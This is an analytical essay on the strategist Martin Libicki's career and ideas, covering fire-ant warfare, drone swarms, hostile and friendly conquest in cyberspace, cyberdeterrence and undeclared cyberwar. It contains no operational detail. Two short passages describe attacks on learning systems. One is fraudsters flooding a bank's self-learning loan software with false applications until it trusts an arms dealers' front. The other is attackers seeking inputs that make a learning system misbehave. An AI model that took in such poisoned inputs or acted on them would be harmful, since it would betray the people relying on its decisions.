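# Martin Libicki's Influence on Cyber Strategy

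## Libicki's career, teaching and audiences

Martin C. Libicki is an American analyst who has written about information warfare and cyberwar since the early 1990s, at the National Defense University, the RAND Corporation (a non-profit research organisation) and the US Naval Academy. His main works are *The Mesh and the Net* (1994), *Conquest in Cyberspace* (2007), several RAND reports on deterrence and escalation, a 2012 essay arguing that cyberspace is not a warfighting domain, and a long textbook, *Cyberspace in Peace and War*. Most of his audience works for the American military or close to it.

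Cyberspace means the world's networked computers, the software that runs them and the information they hold. The Strauss Center's *Cyberwar, Deterrence, and the Escalation Lattice* (2023) summarises a lecture in which Libicki sorted hostile operations by the layer of cyberspace they target. He assigned electronic warfare to the physical layer, cyber operations to the virtual layer and information operations to the content layer.

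Cyberwar usually means one state's sustained use of attacks on another's computer systems for strategic or military ends. Libicki defines it a little more loosely. In a CyberWire interview, *Cyberspace in Peace and War author Martin C. Libicki* (2017), he called it the systemic use of operations in cyberspace, "notably cyberattack, for political advantage", and modelled this on war as the systematic use of armed force for the same purpose. His definition excludes much of what newspapers call cyberwar. A spy who copies files from another state's network is doing what states have always done, and Libicki regards that as legitimate, with a few caveats. An attacker, by contrast, interferes with the owner's use of the system by cutting it off from the internet, slowing or stopping it, or changing its instructions or data.

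Libicki thought it implausible that an enemy would carry out a "cyber 9/11" by blacking out the whole American power grid. This was partly because the infrastructure is too varied to fail all at once, and partly because the attacker would gain no political advantage: "Okay, I took down the US power grid. Now what?" An attack on military systems would have an obvious purpose if it kept American forces out of a regional war, as Japan hoped its attack on Pearl Harbor would. He thought the Defense Department should take that threat seriously.

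Doctrine is the official written principles by which armed forces organise, train and fight, so a professor's book is not doctrine, even if many officers have read it. An example of doctrine is Joint Publication 3-12, *Cyberspace Operations*, which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2018.

### From auditing to cyberwar

Libicki came to cyber strategy from outside computing. He took a bachelor's degree in mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then a master's in city and regional planning and a doctorate in economics at the University of California, Berkeley, finishing in 1978. According to the U.S. Naval Academy's undated staff biography, *Dr. Martin Libicki*, he spent three years at the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress. He spent three more on the Navy staff, working on industrial preparedness,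 and twelve at the National Defense University, which educates senior officers and officials. He moved to RAND in 1998, so he would have joined the university in about 1986.

*Full-Bodied Cyber without the Hype* (Tangredi, 2019), a review essay in the Naval War College's journal, ranks Libicki among the first defence analysts to write about what the internet and information warfare meant for security. He thought the threat could be contained because he expected people who knew of the danger to keep critical systems, such as electric power, off the internet. "In this, I was wrong," he wrote two decades later. Tangredi traces the rest of Libicki's career to his recognition of that mistake.

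His training as an economist shows in how he argues. He told The CyberWire that where a private market can do something well, government is unlikely to improve on it. He therefore thought that organisations that suffer the consequences of their own poor security should protect themselves, as they do with locks and roofs, and that they know their own systems better than any federal agency could. Government's role was to support them by funding research, sharing intelligence, prosecuting criminals and putting pressure on other states. He rejected a national firewall because it would be expensive and leaky. By his figures, the federal government was already spending well over half a billion dollars a year on a firewall around its .gov addresses, intruders still got through, and covering the whole country would cost tens of billions.

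Libicki was a senior management scientist at RAND from 1998 to 2016, according to the biography for his July 2016 talk, *The Strategic Uses of Ambiguity in Cyberspace* (Libicki, 2016). He remained affiliated with RAND after that. In the 115th Congress (2017 to the start of 2019), the House Armed Services Committee listed him as a witness and identified him as a professor at the Naval Academy and an adjunct management scientist at RAND.

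Libicki held the Maryellen and Richard Keyser Chair of Cyber Security Studies at the U.S. Naval Academy as of April 2023, the date of the last dated notice, in which the Strauss Center introduced him as its holder. The academy still lists him under both its Cyber Science Department and its Center for Cyber Security Studies, but the listing is weak evidence of his current position. The biography gives the 2016 edition of his textbook as his most recent book, so it must predate the second edition of 2021.

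### Who pays for a RAND report, and who reads it

RAND does most of its defence research for government sponsors. The Air Force, for example, funds a standing division called Project Air Force. A command or staff office brings a question, a team of analysts works on it and briefs the sponsor, other researchers review the draft, and RAND then publishes the unclassified result, usually for free. The sponsor does not have to follow the advice. Sponsorship is therefore good evidence that somebody in the service wanted an answer from Libicki, but it does little to show that anybody acted on it.

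Tangredi credits him with writing or contributing to more than half a dozen studies for the Department of Defense. The RSA Conference's speaker biography from those years, *Martin Libicki*, mentions work on how the Air Force should organise for cyberwar, an information technology strategy for the Justice Department after the attacks of September 2001, and an assessment of a counter-terrorism data programme at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. RAND's *Martin C. Libicki* lists about sixty items under his name for 1999 to 2017, many of them unrelated to cyberwar, such as studies of living conditions in Iraq's Anbar province, the cost of new medical billing codes, the design of a research fund for Qatar, and overruns on the Joint Strike Fighter.

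The same list also includes Libicki's 2013 testimony to two House subcommittees, titled *Managing September 12th in Cyberspace*. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Dr. Martin C. Libicki* (2011) introduced him to the commission, which advises Congress on China.

### Students and lecture audiences

While at RAND, Libicki was a professor at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, where he taught doctoral students in policy analysis, many of whom also worked on RAND projects. He has also taught midshipmen at the Naval Academy, undergraduates who graduate as Navy or Marine Corps officers, and has held adjunct posts at Columbia and Georgetown.

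His time at Annapolis coincides with a large expansion of cyber teaching there. The academy announced a cyber operations major in 2013, and its first 27 graduates were about to finish when Caswell wrote *USNA Graduates First Cyber Operations Midshipmen* (2016). The major is mainly technical, but the U.S. Naval Academy's *Midshipmen Study Human Factors in Cyber Operations* (2020) also lists required work in human factors, law and ethics, and policy. Some graduates may go on to the military's cyber forces, according to the U.S. Naval Academy's *Cyber Operations*. By 2018, midshipmen in all other subjects also had to take two cyber security courses, one in their first year and one in their third, according to a Navy news release in European-Security's *FCC/C10F Commander Gives Cyber Lecture at U.S. Naval Academy* (2018).

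Libicki's part in this is policy. Roberts (2022), in *Book Review*, describes his subjects as cyber policy, cyber warfare and related matters. His being on the faculty is not enough reason to credit him with the compulsory courses.

Libicki's students have plausibly carried his ideas into the services, given where they go after his classes, but nobody appears to have traced this. No published account names a former midshipman or doctoral student and connects that person's later work to his teaching. Such a connection would be hard to establish because officers draft plans and manuals in groups and seldom sign them.

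His guest lectures are better documented. In April 2023 he gave the talk that the Strauss Center summarised, at the LBJ School of Public Affairs at the University of Texas. He began with the basics of cyber operations as a military instrument and then discussed escalation. He told the audience that deterrence rests on attribution (establishing who carried out an attack), clear thresholds, credibility and capability, and that the United States had only capability. In his view, Israel was the one country with credibility, because it had openly used cyber operations to retaliate against Iran. He described three places where a state could set its threshold, without recommending one: between peace and any cyberattack, between cyberattack and non-lethal force, or between cyberattack and lethal force. Each choice, he said, would produce a different pattern of escalation.

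### *Cyberspace in Peace and War*

The textbook, which the Naval Institute Press published in 2016, is his main teaching tool and also reaches people who don't take his classes. Ryan (2017), in *Cyberspace in Peace and War*, a review for the National Defense University's journal PRISM, says it brings together decades of his thinking from his RAND studies and his exchanges with students at several universities. The contents clearly draw on his earlier work. A chapter called "Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities" shares its title with a RAND report he published in 2013, and another takes up the question of his 2012 essay on domains.

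Libicki said he wanted *Cyberspace in Peace and War* to make readers more intelligent consumers of news, users of technical advice and critics of government decisions about cyberspace. The first edition had 34 chapters in five sections, which ran from how an intruder compromises a computer, through espionage, military operations and deterrence, to norms between the United States and China. The publisher's page for *Cyberspace in Peace and War, Second Edition* (2021) dates the second edition to September 2021. Libicki (2021) rearranged the material into 33 chapters in four parts, with 15 chapters on strategy that cover retaliation, attribution, thresholds, escalation and signalling. Roberts also mentions a section on artificial intelligence and how AI systems might deal with one another without people involved. In his CyberWire interview, Libicki had raised a different worry, that attackers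 would search for inputs that make a learning system misbehave, and that restoring an infected machine to its factory state would erase what it had learned.

Reviewers in military journals liked the book but disagreed about how readable it is. Ryan warned that it is difficult and "dense". She said a newcomer would have to look things up and an expert would have to put up with the style. She thought the phrase "hortatory injunctions" was close to a contradiction. More seriously, she complained that some assertions are too definite. Libicki wrote that controlling the effects of a cyberattack means controlling the cyberwarriors, and Ryan objected that nobody can control effects that cascade from one system into another. He also wrote that all cyberattack operations originally came under US Cyber Command, which dates only from 2009, and she asked about the attacks before then. She still found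 the treatment of deterrence particularly useful and recommended the notes to researchers.

David Benson, who taught at the Air Force's graduate school for strategists, reviewed *Cyberspace in Peace and War* for Strategic Studies Quarterly. He found it very enjoyable, jokes included, and called it the organising work that a muddled field had been missing. He compared its structure to Clausewitz's *On War*, but noted that Clausewitz had several thousand years of warfare to draw on, while Libicki was writing about a form of war still almost wholly hypothetical. He conceded that computer scientists might find some of the generalisations hasty. Tangredi judged the book less conceptually deep than Chris Demchak's *Wars of Disruption and Resilience* and less breezy than Singer and Friedman's *Cybersecurity and Cyberwar*, but more thorough. He recommended it to everyone except specialists.

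The second edition was still long. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *Book Review* put it at 250,000 words and described it as four books in one. Hoffman, a former CIA officer, praised the textbook format in his *Book Review* for The Cipher Brief, but asked for a list of definitions and more on insiders who betray or endanger a network. He also disagreed with Libicki's description of Russian behaviour in cyberspace as an enigma, and argued that Russia has a settled strategy of combining cyberattacks with military and covert action.

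There is less evidence that other teachers use the book than the reviews would suggest. *Cyberspace, Conflict, and War* (Anderson, 2023), a master's syllabus at George Washington University, lists two chapters as recommended rather than required reading. Benson had urged strategy teachers to consider the book even if their courses did not cover cyber security. Yet he directed his own school's course on the subject in 2020 and co-taught it in 2021, and the book was not a set text in either year (Benson, Huston and Wright, 2020, *Information and Cyberpower*; Huston and Benson, 2021, *Information, Cyberspace, and Cyber Power*).

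Libicki's 2009 RAND report, *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, seems to have reached at least as wide an audience. San Diego State University's *Cyber Warfare & Cyber Terrorism* includes it among the required readings, and the *Course Syllabus* from DIS, a study-abroad programme, lists it alongside Joint Publication 3-12. The *Reading List* from Virginia Tech's Tech for Humanity Lab recommends it for its account of holding an adversary's assets at risk.

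A handful of syllabi cannot show how common any of this is, and a single book is unlikely to dominate. In *Mapping the Known Unknowns of Cybersecurity Education*, Herr, Laudrain and Smeets compared 32 syllabi on cyber conflict, 27 of them American, and found that few courses shared any readings. Eleven of the thirteen most popular readings were less than seven years old.

### Four degrees of influence

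The Air Force Chief of Staff's reading list once recommended *Cyberspace in Peace and War* to all airmen, from the expert to the novice. The paragraph recommending it used the term "the cyber domain" three times, even though Libicki argues in the book that cyberspace is not a domain.

Influence on strategy therefore has to be separated into four degrees. At the lowest, other writers use one of Libicki's terms, perhaps without knowing that it is his. At the second, they cite his work. At the third, they accept his argument, which can be established only from what they say about it. The highest is adoption, when the people who draft doctrine write the idea into it.

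Citation counts measure the second of these but obscure the others. They give the same weight to an author who builds on Libicki's reasoning, one who lists him in a footnote for completeness, and one who quotes him in order to disagree, as Ryan did over the control of cyberwarriors. Ryan said that readers could benefit from the book without sharing its conclusions. Counts also miss people who borrow a phrase without a reference, and they are nearly useless for doctrine because its drafters rarely credit individual analysts.

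To show that a doctrine manual adopted Libicki's ideas, one needs direct evidence, such as a drafter's recollection, a record of the drafting, or a citation in the manual. A resemblance to his earlier writing is not enough, because officers who watched the same events could have reached the same conclusion without him.

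## Fire-ant warfare and friendly conquest

In *The Mesh and the Net*, Libicki (1994) forecast that masses of small, cheap, networked devices would end the dominance of tanks, warships and manned aircraft. Strategists call these machines platforms because each carries its crew, sensors and weapons together. The forecast was the first of Libicki's ideas that other strategists took up.

Libicki based his forecast on the falling price of computing. By his figures, the number of instructions per second that a dollar bought had doubled every sixteen to twenty months since 1980. Until the late 1970s, a buyer who spent twice as much on a computer got four times the power, so it paid to build big machines. By 1994, small ones gave more computing for the money. Libicki inferred that armies, like offices, would do better to spread their computing across many cheap devices. He called the resulting military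 network the Mesh and its civilian counterpart the Net.

### Pop-up warfare, the Mesh and fire ants

*The Small and the Many*, the second chapter of Libicki (1994), describes three stages of warfare. The first, pop-up warfare, follows from precision-guided weapons, which steer themselves onto a target. Once both sides have them, either can hit whatever stays visible, so tanks, ships and supply dumps have to stay hidden except for brief moments when they move or shoot. Libicki thought a war with the Soviet Union in the 1990s would have looked like this, but the Soviet collapse had left the United States without an enemy able to fight that way.

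Libicki expected that for a decade or two, the United States would be the only side with the Mesh when it fought weaker enemies. The Mesh is a network of sensors in space, in the air, on the ground and under water that finds and tracks battlefield targets. Some sensors scan a wide area, and others locate what the first group detects precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. A commander would soon receive more data than anyone could read, and Libicki thought the hardest problem would be deciding which data each subordinate should get.

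The early Mesh depends on a few expensive sensors that are easy targets. A radar aircraft is large and slow and reveals its position whenever it transmits, so even a fairly backward enemy would try to shoot it down. In fire-ant warfare, the third stage, armies replace such machines with millions of cheap sensors, emitters and small projectiles. Libicki took the image from robotics research at MIT, which treated robots as ants that each did one simple thing, such as avoiding shadows or walking without stumbling. His typical sensor was the size of a penny, with a solar cell on top and a sliver of processor, a battery and a transmitter underneath.

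Scattering the parts also protects them. When a radar's transmitter and receiver share a vehicle, a missile that homes in on the signal destroys both. If the transmitters are some distance from the receiver, the missile destroys only a cheap transmitter.

### Why large platforms lose

Libicki argued that electronics improve every year in ways that help seekers, who must amplify the information an object gives off, far more than hiders, who must suppress it. He compared stealth to pollution control, where the first half of the dirt is easy to remove and each further halving is harder. A submarine can run quietly and a tank can be camouflaged, but both still have mass, take up space and disturb whatever they move through. Designs that defeat one kind of sensor often make the vehicle more conspicuous to another, so no single solution works against a mix of sensors that detect heat, sound, vibration,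 magnetism and chemical traces. He limited the claim to objects large enough to carry a person, and he conceded that a sensor net fine enough to catch everything might not be worth its cost.

Libicki also argued against platforms on cost. He compared a combat aircraft, which cost roughly $50 million at the time, excluding support, with $50 million worth of loitering sensors, emitters and tiny projectiles, some of which would only have to drift into the aircraft's engines. The side with the small devices could lose thousands of them and keep fighting. He did not calculate which side would win, so the comparison illustrates his argument but does not prove it.

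According to Libicki, guidance and control made up as much as 90 percent of a precision weapon's cost, mostly because the weapon had to find the target by itself. A missile that got the target's location from the Mesh could use a much simpler guidance system, so an army could buy enough missiles to swamp a defence.

Libicki concluded that continuous coverage from space would have to wait until satellites were far cheaper. He calculated that a country would need about 4,000 satellites at an altitude of 400 kilometres, 90 in each of 45 orbits, to watch everything between the 60th parallels without a break. He allowed $20 billion for the fleet, or $5 million per satellite, split evenly between building and launching it. At $6,000 a pound, $2.5 million lifts about 417 pounds, or 190 kilograms. (He gave the limit as 400 kilograms, apparently a slip for pounds.) Each satellite would also have to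 transmit 600 megabits a second, about as much as thirty television signals, to refresh the picture every minute. SpaceX has since put a larger fleet into low orbit for Starlink, but those satellites carry communications and do not photograph the ground.

### Weak links and human control

Unlike a tank, whose sights and gun sit in one hull, a Mesh has parts that must communicate through the open air. Libicki considered these links its most prominent vulnerability, since an enemy could jam them or fake their messages. He expected both to be harder than they looked. Jammers of the time mostly disrupted point-to-point signals. Against thousands of scattered devices, a jammer would have to drown out signals in every direction at once, and the power required would make it a highly visible target. The devices could also hop between frequencies, use lasers or sound, or stop transmitting for long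 periods, and digital signatures would expose false messages.

Libicki called deception the Achilles heel of any information system. An enemy could send in decoys until it learned which features the software used to identify a tank, and then build more decoys with only those features.

Libicki was relaxed about human control. A Mesh could remove people from many or even all decisions, but he saw no reason why it had to. Most mines already explode without human approval, and a ship's close-in guns select targets automatically once the crew has switched them on. He argued that conventional weapons pass through several decision points, and that designers could build enough stops into the software, however complex, to limit the risk.

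Later work on swarms, groups of machines that coordinate among themselves, gives some reason to doubt this. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, argues that a swarm's behaviour emerges from interactions among its members that nobody can fully predict. If so, neither preset rules nor a supervisor who can abort the mission can rule out an unintended attack. Libicki's examples, the mine and the ship's gun, are single devices, so his confidence in built-in stops applies less easily to a million devices that react to one another.

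### From fire ants to swarms

John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, who studied networked conflict for RAND, reprinted "The Small and the Many" in their 1997 collection *In Athena's Camp*. In *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (2000), they proposed a doctrine in which dispersed units converge on an enemy from all directions, strike, scatter and strike again. They wrote that swarming relies on what Libicki calls "the many and the small", citing his 1994 book but reversing the words of his phrase. Libicki had also reviewed their study, and they thanked him for pushing them to sharpen it.

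They cited Libicki and accepted at least one of his premises. But their swarm consisted mainly of small units of soldiers, grouped into "pods" and "clusters", while Libicki had wanted to take most of the people off the battlefield.

The companion study *Swarming on the Battlefield* (Edwards 2000) used Libicki's term "pop-up-warfare" in a footnote about concealment, in quotation marks but without crediting him. Its reference list includes *In Athena's Camp* but not Libicki. Nobody besides Libicki seems to have used "fire-ant warfare."

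By the 2010s the argument was common in Washington, but people no longer attached Libicki's name to it. Hammes (2014), in *The Future of Warfare*, wrote that technology was shifting the advantage from the "few and complex" to the "many and simple". He calculated that a navy could buy 17,500 underwater drones, at about $100,000 each, for the price of one Virginia-class submarine. This applies Libicki's $50 million comparison to naval warfare, but Hammes credited Arquilla and Ronfeldt. Scharre (2015), in *Unleash the Swarm*, credited the same pair, along with Hammes and Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense. Hammes (2020) made the case again in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, which appeared in a volume from the National Defense University, the original publisher of Libicki's book.

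Scharre reported that in November 2014 Frank Kendall, an under secretary of defense, asked the Defense Science Board to compare large numbers of simple, disposable objects with small numbers of complex ones. In 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator Initiative, which Hälterlein describes as an effort to field thousands of expendable autonomous systems quickly. Both resemble what Libicki had recommended, but no evidence connects either to him. Hälterlein's history of military swarming covers complexity science and the work of Arquilla and Ronfeldt, but not Libicki.

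The idea spread without the name "fire-ant warfare" and mostly without credit to Libicki. One line of influence is documented, from Libicki to Arquilla and Ronfeldt and from them to Hammes and Scharre. The second step is weak evidence of Libicki's influence, because Hammes built his case on hobbyists' aircraft, farm drones and 3D printing, and anyone who watched their prices fall could have reached the same conclusion without reading Libicki's 1994 book.

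### The forecast and the war in Ukraine

Libicki expected most elements of the new battlefield to arrive by 2010. They took longer, and their first test in a large war has come in Ukraine.

Libicki was broadly right about price and numbers. Meduza's *How drones change everything, and nothing* (2025) describes drones as principal weapons of the war, with both armies relying less on artillery. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, finds that uncrewed systems in the air, on land and at sea have reshaped the fighting at every level, from the individual soldier to strategic command. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, considers the mass use of cheap, disposable, networked technology the defining feature of the war. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small exploding drones against the bases of Russia's long-range bombers. The bombers were on the ground, which made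 them much easier targets than the aircraft in Libicki's $50 million contest.

Libicki's forecast looks weakest on networking. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded earlier in the war that drones had brought evolutionary rather than revolutionary change to the battlefield. People still piloted most of them, the drones were not broadly networked together, and their small size kept their effects local. Neither side gained a decisive edge, because each quickly copied the other's commercial parts and techniques. Libicki had foreseen the copying, but drones piloted by radio are very different from a Mesh, in which the devices work together to find the target.

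American soldiers still disagree about the significance of cheap drones. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, from the US Army War College, describes senior Army leaders who play down their importance and other sceptics who see only the latest shift in the balance between attack and defence. Both groups have found support for their views in the same campaigns.

Libicki's forecast of how the war would be fought gets less attention but was more accurate. He wrote that a Mesh would favour the defender, that attackers would have to creep forward looking for gaps, and that each side could wreck the other's civilian infrastructure but not occupy its territory. He thought the result might resemble a mutual siege, which is a fair description of much of the fighting in Ukraine.

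Jamming, which Libicki expected to be difficult, is part of the daily fighting in Ukraine. Fried lists small electromagnetic warfare systems among the war's characteristic weapons, and the Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon body, describes a race between drones and counter-drone measures that some Ukrainians call a "duel between sword and shield". Both armies now control some drones through long fibre-optic cables, which leave no radio link to jam. Hälterlein reports that the German company Helsing says its HX-2 drone can find and attack a target without any signal. This is the manufacturer's own claim, but Helsing would have little reason to advertise it if its customers could ignore jamming.

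Yet the war has not really tested his reasoning. The link between one pilot and one drone is the kind of point-to-point signal that he thought jammers could already disrupt. He was optimistic about networks of thousands of devices with many paths between them, which nobody has fielded on the scale he imagined. He also qualified his forecast in an epilogue, listing four things that might spoil it: weapons of mass destruction, electronic countermeasures over a wide area, slow progress in artificial intelligence, and the persistence of old weapons and institutions.

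### Hostile conquest

The other half of the 1994 book, on the civilian Net, led towards the subject Libicki is now better known for. In it, he imagined a bank whose loan software learns from experience. Fraudsters flood the software with false applications until it changes its own rules and begins to trust another bank that is a front for arms dealers. An attacker could do great harm this way, but Libicki noted that corrections also travel fast on a network, and that owners can cut their most important systems off from outside inputs.

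Libicki developed the point in *Conquest in Cyberspace*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2007. Hostile conquest means seizing, corrupting or disabling another party's information systems against its will. He argued that this is hard to sustain. An intruder gets in only through flaws in the system or its users' mistakes, and the owner can fix both. Once the owner notices the damage, he can disconnect the machine, fix the flaw and restore a clean copy, and the intruder has to find another way in. An invading army that takes a town does not face this problem, because the inhabitants cannot redesign the streets.

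In Libicki's three-layer model, an attacker who controls a system's software may still fail to change what its users believe. He treated false information largely as a kind of noise, which organisations already cope with by filtering what they receive and checking it against other sources.

The whole argument depends on owners who look after their systems, and Libicki later admitted that he had once expected too much of them.

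### Friendly conquest

Libicki thought that a state could gain more lasting influence by letting others into its information systems. In friendly conquest, the owner of a useful system offers access to it, and others connect because they want the service. They buy compatible equipment, train their staff on it and arrange their work around it, until leaving would be harder than staying. The owner can then influence how they work and what they know without breaking into their systems.

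One of the book's examples is geospatial data, meaning maps, satellite images and the software that combines them. A state that shares a good geospatial service gives other states less reason to build their own. Once their planners rely on it, the supplier has some control over what they can see.

Friendly conquest is close to soft power, the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for getting what one wants through attraction instead of threats or payment. In 1994, Libicki had already counted the appeal of American language, culture and ideas as a national security asset. Both kinds of influence start with a free choice, but friendly conquest can be harder to escape once the attraction fades. An audience that tires of American films can stop watching them at once, while an air force that has built its planning around American data may need years to replace it.

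Dependence also makes both sides vulnerable. The supplier could watch the user, feed it false data or cut it off. The supplier has also let outsiders into its system, and their poor security may become its problem. Political consequences weaken the supplier's threat to cut off service. In *The Mesh and the Net*, Libicki had already noted that the Pentagon could deny other people services such as its GPS satellite navigation signals, but that doing so became politically harder every year.

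"Friendly conquest" does not seem to have become a common term either. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave a similar idea a more successful name in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), an article on how states exploit networks that others cannot easily leave. They focused mainly on coercion, through surveillance and cutting rivals off from banking and the internet. Libicki emphasized the earlier step, when the other side still wants to join.

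## Deterrence, displays of cyber capability and undeclared cyberwar

In *Conquest in Cyberspace*, Libicki argued that hostile conquest was hard to sustain because owners repair the systems that intruders break into. Two years later, in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, Libicki (2009) applied much the same reasoning to threats, arguing that a state would struggle to deter cyberattacks by threatening to retaliate with its own.

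RAND did the study for the US Air Force, which wanted to know what its phrase "fly and fight in cyberspace" meant in practice. Lieutenant General Robert Elder, who commanded the Eighth Air Force, sponsored it. Libicki wanted to test a suggestion by General Cartwright, a senior American commander, that the United States needed the ability to do to others in cyberspace what they might do to it. He defined cyberdeterrence narrowly, as the threat of reprisal in kind. This definition excludes prosecution, sanctions and air strikes, though they may also discourage hackers.

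### Why nuclear deterrence transfers badly

Libicki posed nine questions for a state considering retaliation in cyberspace, based on how cyberwar differs from nuclear war. During the Cold War, each superpower would have known who had fired a nuclear missile at it and roughly what a missile fired back would destroy. The thousandth bomb could be as powerful as the first, others were unlikely to join in, and there was no worse form of war to escalate to. Libicki considered three of the questions critical: whether the state knows who attacked, whether it can put the attacker's assets at risk, and whether it can do so repeatedly.

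The 2007 cyberattack on Estonia showed how hard it could be to identify an attacker. After the government moved a Russian war memorial out of central Tallinn, thousands of hijacked computers flooded the country's bank and government websites with traffic. Investigators traced some of it to the Kremlin, but the only person convicted by the time Libicki wrote was an Estonian of Russian descent. The Russian state might have ordered the attack, tolerated it or had nothing to do with it. If Estonia had struck back, it could easily have hit the wrong party.

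A retaliator also has to convince the attacker that it has identified the right culprit. The attacker knows what it did, but if it and other states have been carrying out attacks for years, it will wonder why the reprisal came now and why it was the one hit. If it decides that the real reason was a trade dispute, for example, it has no reason to think that stopping its attacks would protect it. The threat of reprisal also encourages attackers to hide better and a suspect's enemies to frame it.

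This part of the argument has held up least well. In *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, Libicki (2018) attributed the attack on Sony to North Korea, the theft of Democratic Party emails to Russia and, "almost certainly", a series of attacks on American banks to Iran. However, a president about to retaliate needs to be more certain of the culprit than a scholar writing years later.

Even a retaliator that knows its target cannot be sure what it will damage. The effect of a cyberattack is harder to predict than a bomb's blast radius because it depends on the state of the target's software at that moment, on defences the attacker may not have seen, and on how quickly the administrators recover. Rehearsing on a copy is of limited help, because the same attack can give different results on the same test range. Libicki thought the worst outcome would be to announce a reprisal, carry it out and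 have nobody notice. Naming the target in advance would make this more likely, since its owner could protect or disconnect it.

An example with invented numbers shows how these doubts combine. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 30 from a successful reprisal. If the victim has a 50 percent chance of identifying the attacker, and the reprisal then has a 50 percent chance of working, the attacker's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 7.5, which is less than its gain. To deter the attack, the victim would have to threaten a loss of more than 40, over four times the attacker's gain. Libicki warned that outsiders would probably see such a punishment as disproportionate, because they would not know how many earlier attacks had gone unpunished.

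Mistaken reprisals weaken deterrence further. If a state that holds back would still be wrongly blamed 10 percent of the time, its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 30 = 1.5. Attacking then adds only 6 to that loss.

The third critical question is whether a state can retaliate repeatedly. A nuclear threat only has to work once, but a state can suffer a cyber reprisal, recover and attack again, so the threat has to remain credible after use. Each reprisal also exposes the flaw it exploited. Even if the first one hurt, the attacker may believe that its repairs have made it safe. The original attacker runs out of flaws to exploit in the same way, and Libicki concluded that deterrence would matter less, relative to defence, the longer an exchange went on.

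### Third parties, escalation and the case for a threat

In other kinds of war, retaliation can disarm an enemy. A cyberattack cannot do this for long, because hackers need little more than skill, a cheap computer and a network connection. Libicki saw an advantage in this, since a government that cannot be disarmed by a first strike can take time to establish who attacked it before retaliating.

Independent hackers may join either side. A retaliating government wants to tell the attacker, "if you stop, we stop", but it cannot promise that these hackers will stop too. Their attacks also make it hard for either government to tell whether the other has stopped. Good defences reduce this problem by keeping out less skilled hackers.

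A state that suffers a cyber reprisal can escalate by answering with missiles. Libicki thought it might do this if it considered the reprisal undeserved, faced pressure at home, or expected to lose in cyberspace but win elsewhere. It could also threaten missile strikes in advance, making the threat of cyber reprisal look like a bluff. Escalation worried nuclear strategists less, because an enemy that had already used nuclear weapons had little worse to threaten.

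His remaining questions concern thresholds, targets and private companies. A state that promises to punish every intrusion will have to investigate trivial ones, but if it sets a threshold of, say, $1 million in damage, it must prove that an attack crossed it. Some attackers have few networks worth hitting in retaliation. And if a government treats cyberattacks as acts of war, an electricity company may be able to disclaim responsibility for a blackout caused by one, which gives it less reason to pay for security.

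Libicki thought a threat of cyber reprisal was more credible than a nuclear one, because the retaliator would probably survive the response. He also allowed that the United States might already be benefiting from an unstated threat, since no other state had seriously attacked it in cyberspace. He advised trying diplomatic, economic and legal measures first, and treating defence as the Air Force's most important work in cyberspace.

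### Whether to make the threat explicit

In an appendix to the RAND report, Libicki asked whether the United States should announce a policy of retaliation or leave the possibility unstated. He gave the possible harms informal names: "ouch" is the damage from the attack, "wimpy" is the loss of face from doing nothing, "risky" is the danger of a wider fight after retaliating against the right state, and "oops" is the harm from retaliating against the wrong one.

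The damage has already happened, so it does not affect the choice of response. Let *p* be the probability that the main suspect attacked, and *s* the probability that some state did. The two choices then cost:

- Do nothing: *s* × wimpy
- Retaliate: *p* × risky + (1 − *p*) × oops

Libicki assumed that an announced policy makes inaction more embarrassing and retaliation somewhat less damaging to the state, because it is keeping its word. An awkward consequence is that the policy lowers how sure a government needs to be of its suspect before retaliating. Suppose some state certainly attacked, and retaliating against the wrong one ("oops") carries a penalty of 20. With an announced policy, suppose the penalty is 10 for inaction ("wimpy") and 5 for retaliating against the right state ("risky"). Retaliation then has the lower expected penalty once the government is more than 67 percent sure of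 its suspect. If those penalties are 7 and 6 without the policy, the government should wait until it is about 93 percent sure.

The numbers are invented, but Libicki's assumptions imply that an explicit threat pushes a government to act on weaker evidence. However, the threat should also prevent some attacks, and he did not claim that one policy was always better.

### Sub rosa cyberwar and non-obvious warfare

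Sub rosa cyberwar is conflict that neither side publicly acknowledges. Libicki identified two conditions that make it possible. The public may be unable to see the damage from some cyberattacks, and it may be very hard to establish who carried them out. Corruption of data deep inside a ministry's network may meet both conditions, while a tank battle meets neither.

Both governments may prefer silence because it leaves them free to negotiate or back down. Leaders come under pressure to take revenge once the public knows about an attack, while secrecy lets them make concessions and give some other reason for them. The victim also avoids revealing its weaknesses to other enemies. But going public can rally citizens and persuade them to take security seriously, and it lets the owners of failed systems blame a foreign enemy.

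Secrecy removes the scrutiny that might stop officials from doing things they could not defend in public. Libicki thought the hackers on both sides might be too confident that nobody else would find out. A third state that was watching could expose the conflict whenever it chose.

Non-obvious warfare is a wider idea than sub rosa cyberwar. In *The Specter of Non-Obvious Warfare*, Libicki (2012) used the term for conflict in which the attacker's identity, or even whether an attack has occurred, is ambiguous. Besides cyberattacks, his list included attacks on satellites, electronic jamming, drones, sabotage, proxy forces, weapons of mass destruction and secret intelligence support for someone else's war. The victim of non-obvious warfare may not know what is happening, whereas in sub rosa cyberwar both governments may know and keep silent about it.

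Libicki's main example was Stuxnet, a computer worm that made uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant destroy themselves. Until investigators found and analysed it, the Iranians did not know why their equipment was wearing out so fast. Slowing Iran's nuclear programme benefited Israel whether or not anyone could prove that Israel was responsible. Most military aims cannot be achieved anonymously. For example, a state cannot occupy a capital without revealing itself, and it cannot warn others to leave it alone if they do not know who sent the warning.

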